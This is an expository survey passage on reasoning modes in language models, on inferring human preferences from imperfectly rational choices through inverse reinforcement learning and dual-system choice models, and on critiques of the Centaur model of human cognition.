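The Qwen3 rows give the most direct comparison because the same network ran in both modes. Reasoning raised every score on ToMBench and lowered every score on ToMATO. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning breaks down on complex social problems.

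A limit on output length may account for part of this. Wherever they could, the researchers capped a model's output at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses on HiToM clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so many of them may have been cut off before the model reached an answer. Consistent with this explanation, Qwen3-8B's score rose to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. That score is well above its score without reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning was useful. The cap may also have affected o3 at high effort, if it applied to that model.

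The researchers also found a weakness unrelated to length. Reasoning models did much better on HiToM when they removed the multiple-choice options from the questions. When given the options, the models tended to look for the best fit instead of working out who believed what.

The two modes also succeeded on different questions. On HiToM's deepest level, Qwen3-32B answered 58 questions correctly in both modes, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without. A monitor that always picked the right mode would have got 146 right, against 107 for reasoning alone. A real monitor would do worse, because some of the 39 were probably lucky guesses. All nine models are well behind today's best, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

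On other tasks, reasoning clearly helps. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated gathering evidence from drawing conclusions, and found that extended reasoning made models much better at drawing conclusions.

### What choosing the mode saves

Developers charge for reasoning tokens and let customers choose how much reasoning to buy. According to *Exstill*, raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and required about 2.5 times as many tokens. Each additional right answer took, on average, about 11 times as many tokens as a right answer at the lower setting. The extra expense may be worthwhile for a medical question but not for sorting email.

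*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that when reasoning was on, it made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of the text that models generated. Higher reasoning effort often improved accuracy only slightly. The paper recommends paying for reasoning where it measurably improves answers and avoiding it for tasks like looking something up or formatting text.

If a program can check the answers, several quick attempts may be better than one slow one. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested this on mathematical proofs that software can verify. On one set of theorems, a model that reasoned at length proved 34.8% with one attempt per theorem. When it skipped the reasoning step and made several attempts at each, it proved 36.4%, in less than a sixth of the time and with about a quarter of the tokens.

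A program may not need to generate text to choose from a fixed list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives examples such as deciding whether an email is spam, which tool an agent should use and how urgent a complaint is. It estimates that specialised models make such decisions in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while language models typically take 0.5 to 5 seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much. These ranges depend heavily on the hardware and the size of the models. In Kaltenpoth and colleagues' shop, the decision models completed a shopping trip in 5.8 seconds for about a tenth of a cent, which made them 8 to 19 times faster and 60 to 280 times cheaper than the language models.

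A designer can also combine the two and send only the doubtful cases to a language model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decision model takes 0.05 seconds and passes on the 30% of requests it is least sure about, and that the language model takes 2 seconds. The average time is

0.05 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.65 seconds

which is about a third of what the language model would take alone. How many errors this lets through depends on the decision model's confidence. If it is wrong on 10% of requests and its confidence has nothing to do with its accuracy, it will keep 70% of those errors, and 7% of all requests will get a wrong answer. If it is always least confident where it is wrong, the language model will see every one of them.

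Zhong and colleagues chose the mode separately for each kind of action. Their DualSpec system speeds up research agents, which answer questions by alternating between two actions. In a Search, the agent writes a query for a search engine. In a Visit, it picks one of the resulting pages and specifies what to extract from it. The researchers switched off reasoning for one action at a time and measured how many questions the agent answered correctly, to see where reasoning mattered.

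| | MiroThinker | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before every action | 63.1% | 29.1% |
| No reasoning before a Search | 57.3% | 23.3% |
| No reasoning before a Visit | 64.1% | 28.2% |

On a test of 103 questions, each of the two models got six fewer right when it did not reason before a Search. When the models did not reason before a Visit, one got one more right and the other got one fewer. Six questions is a small difference, but it was the same for both models.

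DualSpec uses this result to save time. A small model with reasoning drafts the next action while the large model drafts a Visit without reasoning. The program selects one of the drafts, and the agent carries it out if the large model is confident enough in it. Agents ran up to 3.28 times as fast as agents that reasoned before every action, with comparable accuracy.

Zhong and colleagues call Search a System 2 action and Visit a System 1 action, but they explain the difference using probabilities. They measure a model's uncertainty about an action as the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. If the tokens of a web address each have a probability of 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.11. If the tokens of a search query each have a probability of 0.3, it is 1.20. Many different queries may be reasonable, whereas for a Visit the model chooses from a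 short list of pages. The model is therefore more uncertain about Search at first, and reasoning reduces that uncertainty by more. A model can be confidently wrong, so the accuracy figures are more important evidence than the reduction in uncertainty.

These savings do not depend on the model thinking as people do, since an engineer can find them by switching off reasoning for each action in turn and counting the correct answers. The analogy could even mislead someone looking for a "System 1" to handle Visits into choosing the smallest and quickest model available. When Zhong and colleagues gave MiroThinker's Visits to a small model, accuracy fell to 56.3% with reasoning and 54.4% without it. Visits needed a large model that answered directly, and the distinction between fast and slow thinking does not specify how large a model should be.

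## Inferring what a person wants from what they choose

A program that shops, plans or recommends for someone needs information about what that person wants. People find it hard to specify their wants in full, so researchers have tried to work them out from behaviour. The main method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that would explain a person's behaviour. The reward is a number for how much the person values each action or outcome. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that earns a given reward.

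In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem of inferring what a person wants from what they choose. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a reward to pursue. An agent that only copies what a person does also copies their mistakes and has little guidance in unfamiliar places. If it instead learns that a driver wants to arrive quickly and safely, it can plan a route through a town the driver has never visited.

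A program that infers a person's reward function from their behaviour needs a model of how people choose. People don't always do what is best by their own standards, so their choices don't always directly show what they want. The program therefore has to assume something about how people fall short of those standards.

### Noisy rationality

The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose better options but make random errors. The probability of an action a is

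P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

Here Q(a) is the value of action a to the person, including whatever it leads to later, and ∝ means "is proportional to". β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect rationality. If cake is worth 1 more than fruit to someone, they choose cake 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

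The most popular model of random choice in reward inference, according to Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) in *Human irrationality*, treats every choice of a less valued option as a slip. Slips are more likely when two options are close in value, but they don't favour any particular kind of option, such as whatever is in front of the person. If a bias repeatedly pushes someone the same way, the model can therefore only treat the resulting choices as evidence of what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

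Suppose a customer takes cake on 70% of visits to a bakery and fruit on the rest. When ordering the night before, the same customer asks for cake only 20% of the time. With two options, noisy rationality implies

β × (value of cake − value of fruit) = ln(share choosing cake ÷ share choosing fruit)

The visits give ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85, which suggests the customer prefers cake, but the orders give ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) = −1.39, which suggests the customer prefers fruit. Fitting one set of values to both records doesn't help. With equal numbers of visits and orders, the model would predict cake 45% of the time in both settings, but the customer chose it 70% of the time on visits and 20% of the time in orders.

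Other models fit both records exactly:

| Explanation | Cake at the counter | Cake ordered the night before | What the customer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic process grabs cake on 62.5% of visits | 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 | Usually fruit |
| Wants change with hunger, and the customer never errs | 0.7 | 0.2 | Usually cake when hungry, usually fruit otherwise |
| On 71.4% of orders, the customer fails to imagine tomorrow's hunger and asks for fruit | 0.7 | 0.286 × 0.7 = 0.2 | Usually cake |

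Most of the cake choices are mistakes under the two-system model in the top row, while most of the fruit orders are mistakes under the model in the bottom row. A baker who wanted to help would hide the cake if the first model were right and question the fruit order if the second were.

Experiments could rule out some of these explanations, for example by feeding the customer before a visit or moving the cake out of sight. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than after lunch. An automatic grab at the counter cannot explain this difference, because the snacks would not arrive for a week. But knowing that hunger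 influenced a choice does not settle whether the choice was a mistake.

### Why more data does not separate wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They assume the program is given exactly what the person would do in every situation, so observing the person for longer cannot help.

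For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. The following explanations therefore fit everybody:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and chooses perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and always makes the worst possible choice.

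When many explanations are possible, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any complete explanation can generate the person's behaviour by running the planner on the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that describes the behaviour. Each of the three absurd explanations is only a few lines longer than that program, so they are about as short as any explanation can be.

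Sensible explanations probably need more code, because they must specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. Part of their evidence is that judgments about what is rational differ between people from different cultures, and even within the same person on different occasions.

Whether or not the conjecture is true, every sensible explanation has a twin that reverses both the reward and the planner. If one explanation is that the bakery customer likes fruit and is fairly good at getting it, its twin is that the customer dislikes fruit and is equally bad at avoiding it. The twin takes almost no extra code, so a preference for simplicity cannot exclude it. A program that adopted the twin would work against the customer.

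Not knowing how rational a person is creates a worse ambiguity than the ones researchers already knew about. Some of those are harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, changes nobody's choices, so a program doesn't need to distinguish the original values from the doubled ones. Others can be resolved by observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity about rationality is not harmless, and observing the person in more environments doesn't resolve it.

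Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable planning. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody else wants. The two-system explanation of the bakery records also relies on one, that an automatic grab expresses no want. The data can supply the figures of 62.5% and 20%, but not this assumption.

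### Building known biases into the model

Owain Evans and his colleagues added specific biases to the noisy-rational model. One was hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + k × delay. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth 110 ÷ 2 = $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. A month ahead, $100 after 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 after 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

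A naive planner does not foresee that temptation will change their mind, while a sophisticated planner does. Suppose two people prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, but find doughnuts tempting up close. The naive planner takes the shortest route to the café, passes the doughnut shop and stops there. The sophisticated planner takes a longer route that avoids it. An observer who sees the detour can therefore infer the temptation, even though the sophisticated planner never gave in to it.

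In one test, Owain Evans and colleagues gave their model data on a person who went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. A model without discounting infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Theirs gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. When they showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% said the person preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to show that people favour this answer, but it shows that many don't simply count choices.

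Other experiments suggest that people need to know someone's past choices before they blame temptation. After seeing someone go to the café on earlier trips, 120 participants rated temptation as the best explanation for a stop at the doughnut shop. Participants who had not seen those trips more often suggested that the person liked that shop or did not know about a nearer one.

Hyperbolic discounting could also explain the bakery records with a single process. At the counter, the pleasure of cake is immediate and any harm to health comes later, while the night before, both are in the future. In this model too, the cake counts as a lapse only because the researchers define a person's real preferences by how much the person values each outcome before discounting.

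Building a particular bias into a program that infers preferences is risky, because the person may have a different bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that assumed hyperbolic discounting might instead conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

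Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the program knew what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person was close to rational. They tested this on 12 simulated people who moved around 14 × 14 grids. Six were either perfectly rational or had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six were the same but with random noise in their choices. The table shows how much of the available reward a program could earn by acting on what it had inferred, averaged over each group of six.

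| How the program modelled the person | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on perfectly rational choices | 87% | 47% |
| Neural network trained on noisily rational choices | 75% | 85% |
| Neural network that learned the person's planner, with some wants known | 87% | 92% |
| Exact calculation that assumed near-perfect rationality | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate neural network is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. This holds only for people whose choices contain no noise, for whom the exact calculation did best even when they were biased. When choices were noisy, learning the planner did far better than the exact calculation, although an exact calculation that allowed for noise might have done even better. Real people's choices are noisy, so the results are more encouraging for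 learning than Shah and colleagues conclude.

They also tested the program without the assumption that people are roughly rational. When it had no known wants to learn from and did not start from a rational planner, it earned between −4% and 3% of the available reward, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

Even with these assumptions, the method may not work on people because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, hurrying affects people differently in logic puzzles than in economic games.

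### When irrationality helps and when a wrong model harms

Chan and colleagues found that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the program knows how the person is irrational. For example, random errors can reveal how strongly someone prefers one option to another, whereas perfectly rational choices reveal only which one they prefer. This is because people who make random errors make fewer of them when the difference between the options is large.

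Systematic biases can also help reveal what a person wants. In a driving simulation, a program had to infer which of four sets of priorities a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, whatever their priorities, so the program learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so watching them removed half of the program's uncertainty.

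Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality. In small random environments, seven of them had at least one setting that made an agent's preferences easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The comparison used the best setting of each kind, so it shows that irrationality can help inference, but not that it usually does.

Using the wrong model of a person did much more harm than the person's irrationality. When the program treated systematically biased people as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than its guesses before it had observed any behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they cannot see a larger one further away. The program concludes that the larger reward isn't worth much to them, and observing the same choice again only makes it more confident.

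The human model does not have to be perfect. In many cases, a program that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or one that confused two forms of short-sightedness, did better than a program that assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging for coarse models, although Chan and colleagues did not test a two-system model and used only simulated people.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why some errors are harmless. If a person behaves as though their reward were slightly different from their real one, the inferred reward works about as well in new environments as the person's own behaviour does. Misjudging β is this kind of error, within limits. If the true β is twice what the program assumes, every inferred value is doubled, but their order stays the same. The guarantee would not help with the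 bakery customer if they really want fruit, because their behaviour at the counter fits the opposite preference.

Other recent work drops the assumption that people always reason the same way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models people who look further ahead in some situations than in others, which might suit a customer who plans carefully at home but not at the counter. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models people who are still finding out what works. A newcomer to the bakery may buy several kinds of cake just to find out which is good, and a program that assumed the newcomer's habits were settled would misinterpret those early purchases.

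A person's beliefs are as hard to infer as their wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much behaviour can reveal about an agent's model of the world, and what the agent might do in new circumstances given what the observer cannot know. The same difficulty arises in the two-step task, where players with the same fitted weight may have different beliefs about how the task works.

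### What language models assume about people

A language model's answers can imply a formula for human choice, even though the model has no explicit one. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked five models to predict what people would choose in 9,831 problems about gambles. A typical problem offers a guaranteed $5 or a 50% chance of $10. A simple rational rule is to choose the gamble with the higher expected value, or average payout.

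People's choices correlated at 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting those choices, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with what people chose. Its answers were closer to people's real choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose instead. GPT-4o and the other models in the study date from 2024, so newer models may make different assumptions.

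The researchers also tested inferences from choices to preferences. They described choices between bags of sweets and asked which choices gave stronger evidence that someone liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. The model agreed with people because both tend to assume that others choose rationally.

An assistant that infers wants in this way may therefore seem perceptive to its users while making the same mistakes about other people as they do. The finding also weakens tests that judge a program by whether its inferences match human ones. Owain Evans and his colleagues used such a test, though they also called for other standards.

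### Whether considered preferences are the real ones

Many economists and designers deal with conflicting choices by treating a person's slow, considered preferences as the real ones. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies this view to social media. It compares a platform that gives users more of whatever they click on to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because the guests keep eating, even though the guests may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

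In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each item in a feed triggers System 1 with probability p, and the user then moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a fixed chance that System 2 has had enough and gets no value from anything the user watches afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues use the names of the two systems for vividness and do not rely on the psychology behind them, but they do count System 2's preferences as the user's "actual" ones.

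Suppose System 2 gets 1.5 units of value from each item it wants, and watching any item takes time worth 1 unit elsewhere. After System 2 wants to stop, the user watches p ÷ (1 − p) more items on average, which is 1 item when p is 0.5 and 9 when p is 0.9.

| Feed | Items System 2 wants | Further items | Session length | Value minus time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 15 − 11 = 4 |
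| More worthwhile (p = 0.5) | 18 | 1 | 19 | 27 − 19 = 8 |
| More tempting (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 15 − 19 = −4 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 11 items to 19, so a platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. One doubles the benefit to the user, while the other leaves the user worse off than if they had never opened the app. In the model, System 2 foresees this harm and stops opening the app, which would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit. The harm occurs even though Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants to help its users.

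Infante and colleagues object to the assumption that considered preferences are the real ones. They use the term "preference purification" for the practice of reconstructing what someone would have chosen without errors. In their view, it treats each person as an inner rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Theorists explain the shell's errors in detail but do not explain how the inner agent reaches its consistent preferences.

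Infante and colleagues object to identifying the inner agent with System 2 and the shell with System 1, because nothing in dual-process theory implies that slow thinking produces consistent preferences. They think System 2 evolved later, to help System 1 with difficult problems, and may be unable to make choices by itself. The evolutionary story is doubtful, but their examples support the objection without it. In one experiment, students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups were choosing between the same outcomes, and it isn't obvious that more thought would show either price to be right.

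They also imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. A second character, SuperReasoner, has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do. If nothing determines how to weigh the pleasure against the good, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. Then Joe's inconsistency would not come from an error, and there would be no hidden preference for a program to find.

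Infante and colleagues' objection applies when a person has to balance things that both matter, such as pleasure and health. They accept that people can still make mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that one can identify Joe's real preference without supposing an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets his sugar binges, health matters more to him than sweets. Infante and colleagues answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe's regret depends on the situation too. He regrets the cake in front of the mirror, but if he had brought too little money for cake and had to eat fruit, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria. Asking him which situation represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

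The answer is persuasive if the two regrets are equally common and last equally long. If Joe regrets eating the cake for weeks but regrets skipping it for only a minute, that is some evidence about what matters to him, though we would still have to assume that longer-lasting regrets count for more.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification in another way. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. One can judge that Joe's preferences conflict without imagining a perfect reasoner inside him. This answers the objection that preference purification relies on bad psychology, but consistency alone does not determine which preference Joe should give up, since he would be equally consistent whether he always chose fruit or always chose cake.

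*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result based on four axioms. It finds that approaches differ mainly in which of two axioms they use to infer what is good for a person: that real preferences do not depend on context, or that consumers are sovereign over their own choices. The bakery records show how these can conflict. A program that counts both the order and the visit as what the customer wants must treat the customer's preference as changing with context, while a program that assumes a single preference must overrule one of the choices.

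The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method, which discards choices a person made while unable to attend to or process the relevant information, then ranks two options only if the remaining choices agree. This method can't rank the bakery customer's options without independent evidence that hunger or haste impaired one set of choices. Without a ranking, an assistant could ask the customer what to do, but the answer might depend on when it asked.

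Sugden has since argued for abandoning the search for hidden preferences. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants economics to rest on contractarianism, which judges arrangements by whether the people concerned could agree to them. An assistant designed in this spirit might let the customer order fruit at night and change the order at the counter, without deciding which choice was the real one.

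## Predicting human choices with a two-part formula and with a trained model

A program that predicts people's choices can use a very simple description of those people or a very detailed one. Two economists have reduced the two-system model to a formula that needs only a ranking and four adjustable numbers to describe choices among four options. A team of psychologists and AI researchers has trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on more than ten million choices from experiments, without building in any division between fast and slow thinking.

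### A formula with two parts

Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, represent System 1 by the Luce rule. Every option has a weight, w, for how attractive it is, and the chance that a person picks it is its share of the total weight. System 2 always picks the available option that ranks highest in the person's considered preferences. If d is the probability that System 2 makes the choice, the probability of choosing option x is

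P(x) = (1 − d) × w(x) ÷ (sum of the weights) + d × best(x)

where best(x) is 1 for the highest-ranked option and 0 for the others. Suppose three dishes have weights of 3, 2 and 1, System 2 ranks them in the same order, and d is 0.6.

| Dish | System 1 alone | System 2 alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (weight 3) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 = 0.80 |
| B (weight 2) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.13 |
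| C (weight 1) | 0.17 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.17 = 0.07 |

The weights don't have to agree with the ranking. Sweets beside a till might have the largest weight and the lowest rank.

When its weights are exp(βQ), the Luce rule is the noisily rational model that researchers commonly use to infer what people want. Masatlioglu and Vu add a second process that makes no mistakes. Their formula specifies only how often that process decides. The formula is compatible with both default-interventionist and parallel models, so a good fit would not help psychologists choose between them.

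### Working backwards from choices

The formula can also be run in reverse, to work out a person's ranking from how the odds between two options change when a third is added. With only A and B on the menu, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.16, or odds of 5.25 to 1. Adding C raises the odds to 6 to 1, because C takes choices only from System 1, and A depends on System 1 less than B does. Under the Luce rule alone, the odds would be 1.5 to 1 on both menus.

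Masatlioglu and Vu prove that the choice probabilities for every pair and every trio of options uniquely determine the ranking, the weights and d. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want. The two results are compatible because Masatlioglu and Vu assume that people's mistakes take a particular form.

They also prove that choice probabilities fit the formula exactly when they meet five conditions (axioms):

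- Every available option has some chance of being picked.
- The changes in the odds imply one consistent ranking of the options.
- Adding an option makes each of the others less likely to be picked.
- When an option disappears, each remaining option gains in proportion to how popular the missing one was. The gain is a fraction of the remaining option's new probability, and the rule leaves out the best option.
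- If one removes each option in turn and notes the gain of the lowest-ranked option left, the gains add up to 1.

In the example, removing B raises C's probability from 0.067 to 0.10, a gain of a third of the new figure. Removing C raises B's probability from 0.133 to 0.16, a gain of a sixth. The first fraction is twice the second, which is the right proportion because B was twice as popular as C. Removing A doubles C's probability, a gain of half the new figure, and the three fractions add up to 1.

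The third condition conflicts with some human behaviour. In the attraction effect, adding a product makes a similar but better one more popular. Masatlioglu and Vu can account for this only by extending the model so that products are sometimes unavailable.

### Predictions that set the formula apart

When the two systems disagree, the formula allows patterns that the Luce rule forbids. Masatlioglu and Vu give an example with four options and d = 0.2. System 2 ranks X first, but X has a weight of only 0.1, while the others have 0.3 each. X loses 40% to 60% when paired with any other option, and it is the least popular option in any set of three, with 31%. When all four are offered, X is the most popular, with 28% against 24% for each of the others, even though someone who counted only choices from the smaller menus would have concluded that people wanted X least.

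Preferences can also appear circular. With d = 0.25 and weights that run opposite to the ranking, a person picks X over Y half the time and Y over Z 55% of the time, but X over Z only 44% of the time.

The formula predicts that the best product keeps a market share of at least d, no matter how many inferior copies appear. Most popular models predict that its share will fall towards zero.

Masatlioglu and Vu's formula gives a less satisfying solution to a well-known puzzle about buses. Suppose commuters split evenly between a train and a red bus, and the city adds an identical blue bus. The Luce rule predicts that the train's share will fall to a third, although the new bus should take passengers mainly from the old one. Their formula can give the train any share between a third and a half, depending on d, but it contains no information about which options are alike. A bicycle with the same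 weight and rank as the blue bus would have the same effect on the train's share.

### What the fitted numbers mean

Masatlioglu and Vu tested the formula on an older experiment in which 88 people chose between pairs of these payments: 7 guilders after one week, 8 after two, 9 after four and 10 after seven. The formula scored 0.95 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.89 for a more flexible model with eight adjustable numbers and 0.45 for the Luce rule. The formula and the flexible model tied on another measure. The ranking of the models is weak evidence because they had only six percentages to fit, one for each pair of payments, but the formula also did well on several other data sets.

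Masatlioglu and Vu assumed that System 2 prefers the earlier, smaller payment, since that was the most common pattern in the data. The fit then gave System 1 a weight of 0.517 for the largest and latest payment and 0.005 for the earliest. Two-system accounts of self-control usually assign these preferences the other way round, with slow thinking restraining impatience. The fit did not use response times, so it provides no evidence about which system is fast.

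The estimate of d, 0.625, may not describe any individual either. If everybody had followed the fitted formula independently on each question, about 11% of people would have chosen the earlier payment all six times. The actual figure was 18%, which suggests that some people were consistently more impatient than others.

The formula is still useful to someone who only needs predictions. A program can calculate them with a few additions and divisions, and a person can see the reason for each one. Masatlioglu and Vu use it to work out how a shopping site should list five products that earn it different amounts, when half of all choices come from System 2. Listing them by profit earns the site 0.47 per customer, while the best order earns 0.53. The best order starts with a moderately profitable product, which even System 2 rates highest because of its prominent position, and ends with the product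 that customers would otherwise like best. A consumer watchdog could use the same calculation to learn which orderings to look for.

But every option needs its own weight and rank. Once a shop has measured these, it can predict choices from larger menus of the same products, but not from menus that include a product it has never sold.

### Centaur and Psych-101

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues set out to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Each record is a plain-English transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, what the person saw, which keys they pressed and what happened next.

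The researchers then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 further on these transcripts to predict only the key presses. They left the original network unchanged and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of its size. They called the resulting model Centaur.

Centaur's score is the average of −ln p over the keys people pressed, where p is the probability Centaur gave to each of those keys, so lower scores are better. The comparison models were Llama before the extra training and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

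| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines, with three to choose from | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law school test | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means that a model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 64%, and a score of 0.56 means 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments.

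The other three rows test progressively less familiar tasks. The new story was the magic carpet version of the two-step task, while Psych-101 contained the spaceship version. Psych-101 also had slot-machine tasks with two machines or more than three, but none with exactly three, and it had no logic questions. Law school tests usually offer five answers. If these logic questions did too, giving each answer equal probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's 1.65. In that case, Centaur's score shows that the training helped, but not that Centaur could predict people's answers well.

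### Whether Centaur uses the task

A model can predict a person's next choice partly from habits such as repeating the last one. Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. Centaur still beat specialised models on some tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the task description, and it did poorly on others when they removed the earlier choices.

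In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one version, they deleted the instructions. In another, they replaced them with an instruction to always answer J. In a third, they left only the list of keys the participant had pressed.

Centaur outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were false or missing, and on two of the four when it had only the list of keys. It did worse in each of these conditions than with the full transcript. If it had followed the false instruction, it would have predicted J every time and its scores would have dropped sharply. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

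The false order is a less decisive test than it appears. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) points out that Centaur is completing a written account of someone else's experiment, not taking part in one. If the account opens with an order to press J and then shows the person pressing other keys, the sensible prediction is that they will keep ignoring the order. Deleting the instructions is a fairer test, but earlier choices and outcomes can reveal much of what the instructions contained. The results matter most for new situations, where a predictor has only a description and no earlier choices to go on.

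Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, answer part of the criticism with tests on 27 experiments. They trained their own models on Psych-101 in much the same way, then removed information in stages. The table shows how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained.

| What the transcript still contained | Advantage that survived |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
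| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Choices, with vague phrases such as "some points" for what people saw and won | −12% |
| Choices and a minimal instruction | −26% |

On average, the models' predictions depended on information about what people had seen and what had happened to them. But without it the models did worse than guessing, which missing information alone should not cause. The unfamiliar wording probably also hurt their predictions, so the test exaggerates how much they normally depend on the missing details. The test is also compatible with Liu and Ding's narrower finding, since removing the instructions made little difference here too.

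### Differences from human behaviour

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested whether Centaur has human limitations. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly recall about seven, and could be prompted to respond in a millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and his colleagues praise Psych-101 as a resource but object that nobody has tested Centaur severely, that it lacks the most basic constraints on human thinking, and that it would explain nothing even if it passed severe tests.

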